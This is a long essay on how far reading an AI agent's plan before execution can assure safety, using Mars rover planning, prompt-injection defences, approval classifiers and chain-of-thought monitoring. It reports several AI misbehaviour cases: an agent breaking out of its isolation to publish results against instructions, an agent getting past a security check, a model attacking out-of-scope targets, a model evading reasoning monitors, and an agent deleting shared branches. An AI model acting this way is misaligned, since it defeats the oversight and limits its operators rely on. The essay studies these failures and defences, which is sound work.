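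Waldram counts 25 incident reports connected with the new system between October 2023 and early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six involved failed activities, and none made the mission return to the old method. Planning took 6.5 hours on average, compared with a goal of five. All these figures come from people at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the planner and operates the rover. No second rover used the old method at the same site, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress is due to the planner.

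### Two drives planned with a language model

The onboard planner decides when a drive happens, but people normally choose the route by marking waypoints, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL used Anthropic's model Claude to do this instead. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

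Claude analysed orbital images and ground-slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a path for the rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own drafts, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language. Engineers then ran the commands through a rover simulation that covered over 500,000 variables.

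JPL and Anthropic describe the human contribution differently. JPL says the route was made "without the input of human route planners", from the same imagery and data that those planners use. Anthropic reports that the rover's drivers reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. The drives are better described as drafted by Claude and corrected by people.

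Claude could not have made up for the missing images by reviewing its own drafts. The drivers' review was useful because it added new evidence, and it was practical because anyone who knows the site can lay a list of waypoints over a picture of the ground. Neither account says whether the simulation gave any warning of the ripples.

Two successful drives are also limited evidence of the routes' quality, because Perseverance's own software steers around obstacles between waypoints and may make up for a mediocre route. Over 90% of the rover's driving has been autonomous, according to Maimone, Verma and colleagues in *Roving on the Edge*. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time, but neither account gives a measurement.

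### Expert staff and hours for each plan

The people who review these plans are specialists. The team that handles Perseverance's driving, arm and sampling has had up to 60 engineers, and staff learned about the onboard planner through a course and repeated rehearsals. Participants in the daily-assistant study had only a short tutorial before they judged a language model's plans. JPL's success with review does not show that people with so little training could review plans successfully.

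The reviewers also have time. The 384 plans average roughly one every two days, and each sol involved about 18 user-requested activities. A person who approves dozens of an assistant's plans a day could not give each one a 6.5-hour shift, a simulation and a discussion with colleagues. The rover missions provide no evidence about how quickly review quality falls when people have only a minute per plan.

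Even experts with hours to plan can misjudge terrain. In 2024, Perseverance's planners expected a hill on the way out of Jezero Crater to be an easy drive, because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The surface was so loose that many drives stopped early. In 2009, Spirit's operators lost the use of their rover's mobility when it got permanently stuck in sand.

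The expertise is also hard to keep. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotics team between September 2024 and December 2025, and that because of budget cuts, the mission could replace only 40% of the staff it had lost.

None of these accounts measures how many faulty plans pass review. Waldram notes that staff caught far more of the onboard planner's problems on the ground than on the rover. This is encouraging, but incident reports cover only problems that somebody noticed. A plan that wasted half a sol, or left out an observation that would have fitted, could pass every check and never be reported.

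## What reading a plan before execution can assure

Most people who approve a machine's plan have far less training and time than Perseverance's reviewers. Anyone who reads a plan, approves it and concludes that nothing unwelcome will happen is relying on five premises:

1. The plan lists everything the agent will do.
2. Execution follows the plan.
3. The reader can tell a bad plan from a good one.
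4. The reader has the time to object, and a reason to.
5. The domain model is right.

The conclusion holds only if all five conditions do. Reading a plan carefully helps little if the agent then ignores it, and an agent that follows its plan faithfully will carry out a bad one too. The first four conditions depend on the plan, the agent and the reader, but the fifth depends on the world, so reading the plan cannot show whether it holds.

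### Sequences, branches and policies

The rover's five-step plan lists almost everything the rover will do, but only at the domain model's level of detail. It includes each drive, the sample and the photo, with every place specified. The single step "Drive from L to R" covers thousands of wheel movements, and the operator has to trust the driving software to choose them.

A fixed sequence also cannot adapt. Suppose the operator doesn't know whether rocks have blocked the track between the lander and the crater, but the rover can see the track from the ridge. A conditional plan might send the rover to the ridge to take the sample and then check the track, with 6 units left. If the track is open, the rover photographs the crater and drives home, using all 6 units. If the track is blocked, it goes straight back with only the sample and has 4 units left.

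A validator could check each branch in turn and confirm that both bring the rover home. An operator who cares more about the photo should still object to the plan. The rover reaches the ridge with 8 units, and photographing the crater and returning over the ridge would take 7 of them. If the rover looked before sampling, it could still choose the photo. To notice this, the operator has to compare the branches and see what the rover gives up before they split.

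Each yes-or-no observation can double the number of branches, so 12 observations allow up to 4,096. A policy gives an action for each state instead of a sequence to read, and even the small rover model has 528 states. A program can follow every branch and test whether the rover always ends at the lander, but the operator then approves that property rather than the individual actions. Perseverance's reviewers similarly approve limits instead of a timeline.

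Long fixed plans are hard to read. At ten seconds a step, a 360-step plan takes an hour to read. Most people would prefer a summary, but a summary can leave out the step that matters, just as the spreadsheet agent's plans left out formulas.

Reading every step may not be enough either, because the harm can come from how the steps combine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that got past a security check during internal use. Each of its steps could look acceptable, but the result would not have been approved. OpenAI responded by monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as each single action.

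### What binds execution to a plan

An executive is the program that carries out a plan. It is bound to an approved plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ if, at every moment, the actions it has taken are exactly a₁, …, aₖ for some k from 0 to n. A bound executive may stop early, but it cannot add, skip, reorder or change an action. If the plan is conditional, the executive must follow the approved branch that matches what it observes. A sensible executive also checks each action's preconditions just before taking the action, and stops if one fails.

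Stopping partway through a plan is not always safe. If the rover stops after the fourth step, it is at the crater with 3 units of charge and a photo it has not brought back. A reviewer therefore has to consider where the plan might halt as well as where it ends. A plan also binds the system only if its executive works, and the Remote Agent experiment showed that the executive can be at fault.

An executive can compare a symbolic action exactly with the approved list. Many language-model agents write a to-do list in ordinary English, then choose their actions one at a time with the list as part of their input. The items have no defined preconditions or effects, so it may be impossible to say whether an action follows the list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example based on an internal incident. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate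 lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Approving a plan that included that item would not have settled which branches the agent could delete.

An agent can also abandon its written instructions, which influence it without restricting what it can do. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained a model specifically to improve this. In one incident, an agent was told to report its results only internally, but the public materials for the task included instructions to publish them. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that isolated it from the outside world, then published the results.

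More explicit instructions help, but they don't bind the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated security tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the model completed an attack on third parties outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, often after recognising the scope in its reasoning. This happened much less often when the testers specified that anything not listed was out of scope. A bound executive would have refused every unlisted action, whatever the model concluded about its scope.

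### Plans fixed before the agent reads anything

Security researchers have designed language-model agents with something closer to a bound executive to prevent prompt injection, in which an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page or email it reads. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that current language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, so the limits must be enforced outside the model.

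One way to protect an agent from injected instructions is to fix its plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "plan-then-execute" pattern in which the model first lists the tool calls it may make, such as reading or sending a message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a design in which a separate program monitors the agent and allows only the planned calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to answer the latest email with the date of the next meeting. The plan is to read the email, look up the date and send a reply. If the email contains an instruction to delete the calendar, the monitor blocks the deletion because it isn't in the plan.

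But the email could still cause the assistant to put the wrong address on the reply. *Design Patterns* acknowledges that an injection can manipulate the inputs to a planned call, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* counts a corrupted value as a successful attack, just as it does an unplanned call. The rover's plan doesn't have this weakness, because it names every place before the operator approves it. The email assistant fills in parts of its plan later, so the user approves sending the reply without seeing everything the assistant will send.

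*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses two defences that work together. The first defence uses two models. One plans and makes the tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly, while the other reads that data and can only return values. The second defence labels each value with its origin and keeps untrusted values out of sensitive places, such as the address on a reply.

These designs make agents less flexible. *The LLMbda Calculus* calls a hard-wired division between two models rigid, and *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that separating planning from execution fails when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. If the user asks an agent to work through a checklist in a document, nobody can write the full plan until the agent has read the checklist. The agent could then write a new plan and ask for approval again, but this takes more of the user's attention.

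### Whether readers catch a bad action

A bound executive will do whatever the reader approved, so the reader's judgement matters more. In the study of a simulated daily assistant, people trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. A much larger test covered single actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask the user before running most commands.

For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent. Once per session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier.

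| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

A second reviewer adds little if it mostly catches what the first already catches. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone, raising the share to 89.6%.

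The testers probably failed through inattention more than lack of skill. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People do not lose the ability to recognise a dangerous command that quickly. The testers also had less reason to object than a real user, because the code was not theirs. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which supported a change to its product. The experiment tested commands in the middle of a task, so it does not show how many bad plans people would catch by reading them at the start.

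### Time and a reason to object

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. The 97% figure doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless. The planted commands are better evidence, because approving them was always a mistake.

The rejection rate for plans is encouraging, since it suggests that many people consider them. A plan arrives once, before the agent has done the work, when changing it takes little effort, whereas a permission request interrupts work that the user wants to finish. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a different design. To show that review catches bad plans, Anthropic would have to compare the quality of rejected and approved plans.

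Frequent approval requests also lead people to stop reviewing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study from earlier in 2026 in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which works only if they notice a problem before it does damage.

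Anthropic responded by automating the approvals. From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans used the classifier by default, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

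An automated reviewer can misjudge what the user has agreed to. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the shared history. If the user had approved a plan that named the exact actions, the classifier could compare the agent's actions with that plan. One careful approval could then replace dozens of hasty ones, though neither company has published a test of that arrangement.

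### A plan compared with a chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A chain of thought can resemble a plan, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, but it supports a different kind of assurance than a symbolic plan does.

| | Symbolic plan | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The actions the agent is to take | Some of the reasoning that leads to an answer or action |
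| What a program can check | Whether each action is allowed and the goal is met, according to the domain model | Whether the text contains signs of a harmful intention |
| Enforcement | An executive can refuse any other action | The model can act differently from what it wrote |
| What may be missing | The reasons for the actions, and wishes that nobody put in the goal | Influences on the model that it did not write down |

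A plan remains useful even if the planner's reasoning is hidden or misleading. If a supplier has secretly told the planner to avoid a track, the operator can still check where the rover will drive, and an executive bound to the plan will keep the rover to that route.

The chain of thought can reveal an agent's purpose, and it is available for tasks nobody has modelled. Office work and programming have no complete domain model, so an agent doing these jobs can't produce a plan that VAL could check. The agent that got round OpenAI's security check said in its reasoning that it was doing so, although each step could look acceptable on its own. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls such monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends using it alongside other safety methods.

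Anthropic also treats the two kinds of check as complementary. A rule may block an action even if the model hid its intentions, and reading the model's reasoning may reveal intentions behind actions that look harmless.

### How far developers can monitor reasoning

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for monitoring a model's chain of thought. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation the model performed. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and catch it better than it would from the model's actions alone.

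Some evidence counts against several of these conditions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Leaving out a hint makes the record of the reasoning incomplete, though it does not make the rest of the reasoning false.

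Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported reassuring results. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

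OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra is better behaved overall, with about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. A model can therefore misbehave less often even though its misbehavior is harder to detect.

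Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor less accurate. Exame reports that in a simulation by the AI Security Institute, a monitor missed 19% of violations when given only Astra's actions and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of cases nor a reason for the decline, and other studies have found that reasoning helps monitors. The monitor may have accepted the model's justifications. To prevent this, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its classifier's input. It found that including them and the results of tool calls made the classifier less accurate.

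Developers still rely on this kind of monitoring. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that the method "has no good substitute now".

Researchers disagree about whether the decline will continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. It relies on two indirect measures that it calls imperfect, how well a model reasons without writing anything and how well it controls what it writes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), however, reports that training models specifically to be easier to monitor largely restored monitoring in models whose reasoning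 had become less informative and improved it in models without that problem. A developer would still have to show that such training works on a model as capable as Astra and holds up when the model is trying to evade the monitor.

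## When the domain model is wrong

The five-step rover plan uses exactly 10 units of charge, so it leaves no charge to spare. Suppose the track between the lander and the crater is open, but soft sand raises the charge needed to cross it to 5 units, while the domain model still gives 3.

| Step | Charge left, according to the model | Charge left on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive from L to R | 8 | 8 |
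| 2. Sample the ridge | 6 | 6 |
| 3. Drive from R to C | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Photograph C | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Drive from C to L | 0 | Rover stops in the sand |

VAL accepts this plan because it is valid in the model, and the explanations don't reveal the error either. A causal chain correctly shows that the last drive takes the rover home. If the operator asks why a trip for the crater photo alone doesn't go over the ridge, the program compares 7 units with 9 and reports that the ridge adds 2. On the real terrain, the direct trip takes 11 units, so the ridge saves 2. An operator who suspects sand and expects the track to take 5 units would be wrongly told that it takes 3. A certificate can even prove that the plan is optimal in the model, although in reality the two goals need at least 11 units and no plan achieves both. All these answers agree because they come from the same model, so their agreement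 is not extra evidence that the rover will get home.

Something similar happened in 2009, when a crust gave way beneath Spirit's wheels and the rover got stuck in the soft soil below. Buntz (2026) recalls in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* that NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. The comparison is loose, since Spirit sank rather than running out of charge, but both plans depended on ground that was softer than it seemed. Reading the plan more carefully would not have revealed what was under the crust.

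### Kinds of error and who could notice them

A domain model can be wrong in several ways, and some are much easier to notice from a plan than others.

| Error | Rover example | What a careful reader of the plan could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The rover has to fold its arm before driving, but the model does not require this | An engineer who knows the arm could object to a drive straight after sampling |
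| Missing or false effect | The model has the drive from C to L use 3 units instead of 5 | Someone who knows about the sand could object, if the plan shows the charge |
| Side effect outside the vocabulary | The wheels crush a mineral crust that scientists want to study | A scientist could object to the route, but a program that has only the model could not |
| Description too coarse | Each drive has one fixed cost, although cold motors use more | Very little, because the plan shows nothing below the level of a drive |
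| Incomplete goal | The rover gets home with no charge left to keep itself warm overnight | Anyone who knows that the rover needs heating could object to the final 0 |

Reading a plan works best for catching an incomplete goal, because the unwanted result is often visible in the plan. To catch the other errors, the reader has to know something that is missing from the domain model.

A model can also be too strict and rule out plans that would work. If the modeller forgot to specify that sampling puts a sample on board, the planner would report that no plan exists, and an operator who knew better would look for the mistake. A model that is too permissive allows plans that fail, as with the cost of 3 for the sandy track. This kind of error is more dangerous because the planner returns a plan that looks normal.

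### Why no list of preconditions is complete

After losing a rover in the sand, a modeller could add a precondition that the track must be firm, but the next rover might fail because a wheel has jammed or a stone has lodged under its body. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named the difficulty of listing every such condition the qualification problem. In one of his examples, crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and it is always possible to think of another condition.

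Adding preconditions also has a drawback. Unlisted facts count as false, so if driving requires a firm track, the rover can't use any track until someone confirms that it is firm. If each drive needed a hundred such confirmations, the rover would rarely drive. McCarthy responded by developing a form of logic in which a program assumes that nothing unusual will prevent an action unless it has evidence to the contrary. An ordinary PDDL model includes a cruder version of that assumption, because it treats the listed preconditions as sufficient. This is usually reasonable, but every plan's validity depends on it.

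People also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. Kim, Chacha and Shah (2013), in *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings*, tested the effect of leaving one out of a model. They asked 23 pairs of people to plan a rescue by text chat in a building with a radioactive leak. A program then inferred each pair's final plan from a coded version of the chat, using VAL to favour valid plans. When the researchers deleted the rule that a robot must inspect a room before people enter, the program's average accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.1%. With no planning model, it was 76.8%.

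The missing rule did little damage because the program also had the conversation, which could outweigh VAL's result. A planner with only the domain model lacks that protection. The accuracy score counts dangerous mistakes the same as any others, so it doesn't show whether any inferred plans sent a medical crew into an uninspected room.

### Testing a domain model

Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati say in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* that writing a domain model is tedious and error-prone, even for planning experts. Engineers can test a model much as programmers test code, by collecting plans that should work and plans that should fail, running a validator on each, and investigating any unexpected result.

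Lin, Grastien and Bercher's *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* also mentions a tool that finds actions that can never be used, usually a sign of a modelling mistake. Another tool checks whether two planning tasks have the same solutions and identifies the actions responsible for any difference. A teacher could use it to compare a student's model with a correct one.

Model checking goes further by testing a property in every state that the model can reach. For example, an engineer might want the rover to always have enough charge to get home. A model checker would soon find a violation, since the rover can use up its charge by taking photographs. The engineer could then forbid any action that leaves too little charge for the return. But because the sandy track uses only 3 units of charge in the model, the new rule would still let the rover be at the crater with 3 units, when every real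 route home takes at least 4. The rover would then be stranded even though the model had passed the test.

These methods are good at finding contradictions, omissions and typing errors. But they compare the model with what the engineer expects, so they cannot correct a mistaken expectation that is also built into the model, which takes evidence from the real world.

### Repairing a model from plans that work

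A plan that has worked in practice is one such piece of evidence, because a model that rejects it must be wrong. Lin, Grastien and Bercher's program looks for the smallest set of changes to preconditions and effects that makes the plan valid. If any set were allowed, the program could delete every precondition and add the whole goal to the last action's effects.

Suppose a modeller has mistakenly made a photo of the ridge a precondition for sampling it. On firm ground the five-step plan works, but the model rejects it at step 2. The program lists the changes that would fix this failure:

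- Remove the precondition from sampling.
- Make driving to a place produce a photo of that place.

If the plan then fails at a later step, the program makes a list for that step too. It chooses changes from the lists with the hitting-set method that Vasileiou and colleagues used for model reconciliation. Here either change is enough by itself. A person can see that the second is absurd, but the two are equally small, so the program has no basis for ranking the first higher.

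Finding a smallest repair is NP-complete for grounded models, but the program was fast in practice. Lin and colleagues planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the actions in 38 domains. The program repaired all but one of 5,460 combinations of a flawed model and a plan within half a second. Of the changes it returned, 72.63% corrected a planted error, compared with 76.43% when there were several plans for each model.

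The remaining changes made the plans valid without correcting a planted error. Lin and colleagues don't regard these percentages as a measure of the method's quality, because calculating them requires knowing which errors were planted. A real modeller doesn't have this information and can only judge whether a proposed change seems sensible.

*A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't need a working plan. Like the search for excuses, it turns possible changes to an unsolvable task into extra actions, but these actions insert missing effects. The user can see from the resulting plan which effects had to be inserted. If the modeller forgot to specify that sampling produces a sample, this method could find the omission.

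The method assumes that the task should have a solution, which is not always true. With the track closed and 10 units of charge, the rover really can't bring back both the sample and the crater photo. A program that tried to make this task solvable by adding effects could change the model so that photographing the crater also puts a ridge sample on board. The user would have to recognise this as nonsense.

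### Learning from plans that fail

A working plan cannot expose a model that is too permissive, because such a model accepts that plan along with some that fail. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses plans that are valid in the model but fail in reality. The user has to identify the action that failed in each of these plans. The program then looks for the smallest repair to the model that makes every working plan valid and makes each failed plan fail at the action the user identified.

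For the stranded rover, the operator would supply the five-step plan and report that step 5 failed. If the model's vocabulary includes "the track is firm", the program could make this a precondition for driving. But the program could instead forbid the rover to leave any place it has photographed. That rule would also block step 5, since the rover has just photographed the crater, and it would allow the first two drives. To exclude that rule, the operator could add a working plan in which the rover photographs the ridge and then drives on.

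Lin and colleagues tested the method on 15 domains with random errors, some of which made the models too strict and others too permissive. Averaging their published results over the domains gives:

| Plans supplied | Changes that fixed a planted error | Planted errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only plans that work | 70% | 26% |
| Plans that work and plans that fail | 67% | 44% |

Failed plans helped the program find more of the errors, but on average more than half remained. The failed plans did not make the program's changes more reliable. Lin and colleagues write that precision, the share of changes that fixed an error, was higher in more than half of the domains, but in their table it is higher in five, the same in three and lower in seven. They attribute the lower values to chance in how the program chooses among equally small repairs. The program repaired almost every domain within 100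 seconds, and many within ten.

They also made three flawed models by hand to imitate the problems robots have with objects that get in the way. In one, a robot arm no longer needed a block to be clear before picking it up. When given both kinds of plan, the program fixed every error in all three models. When given only working plans, it found no repair for two of them, because every plan that worked in reality was also valid in the flawed model.

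Finding a smallest repair is NP-complete for grounded models, even when the program has only failed plans to work from. For ungrounded models, Lin and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard and that exponential time is enough if the program can guess the right repair.

The vocabulary may be a more serious obstacle than the running time. The program can add a fact to a precondition only if the model already defines that fact. If nobody has defined "the track is firm", the program cannot add it. The method also changes only facts, not quantities, so it cannot raise the charge used by the drive from 3 to 5. Forbidding drives over sand would save the rover, but it would also rule out useful trips when the rover has charge to spare.

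The method also depends on a correct diagnosis. Lin and colleagues argue that naming the failed action is reasonable in robotics, where a simulator or the robot itself can show which step failed. But if a wheel motor broke while the rover was in the sand, the diagnosis would have the right step but could still have the wrong cause. The repaired model might then forbid a good track.

### Planning and acting with a doubtful model

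Another option is to include the uncertainty in the model. A modeller could record that driving the track between L and C uses either 3 or 5 units and ask for a plan that works in both cases. With 10 units, no such plan achieves both goals. The rover can safely take the crater photo by going out and back over the ridge, which uses 9 units and avoids the doubtful track, but it then doesn't collect the sample even if the ground turns out to be firm.

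This quickly takes a lot of computation, since 20 items with two possibilities each give more than a million versions of the model. It also covers only the doubts that someone has written down. A general reserve needs no such list, but its size is hard to choose. The direct trip for the crater photo seems to need 7 units, which leaves a reserve of 3. It actually needs 11 because the rover crosses the sand twice, so the reserve is too small.

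Monitoring the rover during the trip can catch errors that nobody expected. A program predicts the charge after each step and compares it with the battery reading. This helps more when a difference appears early. In the five-step plan, every reading matches until the last drive, when it is too late.

The crater-first loop uses the same number of units in the model but crosses the sand first. The rover reaches the crater with 5 units left instead of the predicted 7, and the monitor detects the problem while the rover can still get home. The rover can give up the sample, use 1 unit to take the photo, and use the other 4 to return over the ridge.

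The program must correct the model as well as the battery reading. If it plans again from the crater with 5 units, but in its model the direct track still uses only 3, it will choose the direct return because that appears to use less charge than the ridge. The rover will then get stuck in the same sand that caused the alarm.

Operators can also limit the damage by committing to less at a time. Buntz reports that rover teams typically place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, partly because of hard lessons such as Spirit's. Short stages give people and software more chances to compare the ground with their expectations, although a rover can still get stuck in sand within a single stage.

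### Domain models written by language models

Language models can write domain models from ordinary descriptions, which could save much of the tedious work. A conventional planner then works out the sequence of actions, so the language model doesn't have to.

In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) asked language models to write complete PDDL tasks. A planner tried to solve each one, and VAL checked the resulting plan against a correct reference model. The results below are for natural descriptions of 100 block-stacking problems and 100 logistics problems.

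| Language model | Blocks: plan found | Blocks: plan correct | Logistics: plan found | Logistics: plan correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 79 | 68 | 43 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 81 | 51 | 9 |

On the logistics problems, 36 of the 43 plans found with o3-mini's domain models were wrong. So the fact that a planner finds a plan is poor evidence that the domain model describes the right problem.

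Much of the difficulty came from what natural descriptions leave out. People who read that a block is on top of a stack know that nothing is on that block, but the language models often left this fact out. When the description spelled out every precondition and effect, o3-mini's correct logistics plans rose from 7 to 47. Huang and Zhang also examined 20 of GPT-4o's failures on the natural logistics descriptions and found wrong preconditions in 17 and wrong effects in 9.

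Newer language models handle the standard problems much better, but small changes to those problems still cause errors. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added a one-sentence requirement to each problem, for example that after moving the red block one must immediately move the yellow one. Gemini 3 Flash's PDDL led to correct plans for 97 of 100 block-stacking problems without these requirements, but only 60 with them. The number rose to 76 when the model first wrote PDDL for the problem without the requirement, then edited it to include the requirement and corrected any errors that the software reported.

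Gemini 3 Flash did about as well when it wrote the plan directly, with 98 correct plans before the change and 59 after it. DeepSeek-R1's PDDL gave 69 correct plans before and 40 after. The strongest language models of 2026 would probably score higher, but the drop is informative because real users often have unusual requirements. A rover operator might add that the rover must never leave the crater after dark.

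The benchmarks can count correct plans because the researchers have a reference model. A user who asks a language model for a domain model usually does so because no correct one exists, so the user can run VAL only on the generated model. If the planner worked properly, VAL would accept all 43 plans found with o3-mini's models, including the 36 wrong ones, because each plan is valid in the generated model used to find it.

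A correct plan does not prove that the generated model is right. Huang and colleagues looked for plans that were correct only by luck and found none in a sample of 20. They call the rate negligible, but finding none in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. A user who intends to keep the model should test it on several plans with known outcomes and read the actions that matter most.

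### The same dispute about safety proofs

Proposals to prove that advanced AI systems are safe raise a similar question. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The rover's domain model, goal and validator have the same roles on a much smaller scale.

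Critics object that the proof is only as reliable as the world model. If one wrong number for one track can strand a rover, a model that covers people, economies and living cells will surely contain errors. A capable system that searches for ways to achieve its goal may also be more likely than a person to find actions that the model wrongly permits. People would then trust plans that exploit the model's errors, because those plans came with a proof.

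Supporters can reply that a safety proof only needs a model whose range of possible outcomes includes the real one, not a model that predicts everything correctly. If the track between L and C takes between 3 and 5 units in the model, a proof that the rover gets home covers every value in that range. The trip over the ridge has a stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on the sandy track. People can also examine and correct an explicit world model, which they can't easily do with the assumptions inside a neural network. A monitor can switch to a safe fallback when something happens outside the predicted range.

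This reply works only if the range is wide enough to include the true value and narrow enough to permit useful actions. If every track might use up to 10 units, no round trip is provably safe and the rover has to stay at the lander. Engineers may be able to find suitable limits for a battery, a motor or a well-studied piece of ground. It is much less clear that they could do so for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody knows how to list what those people might do in response.
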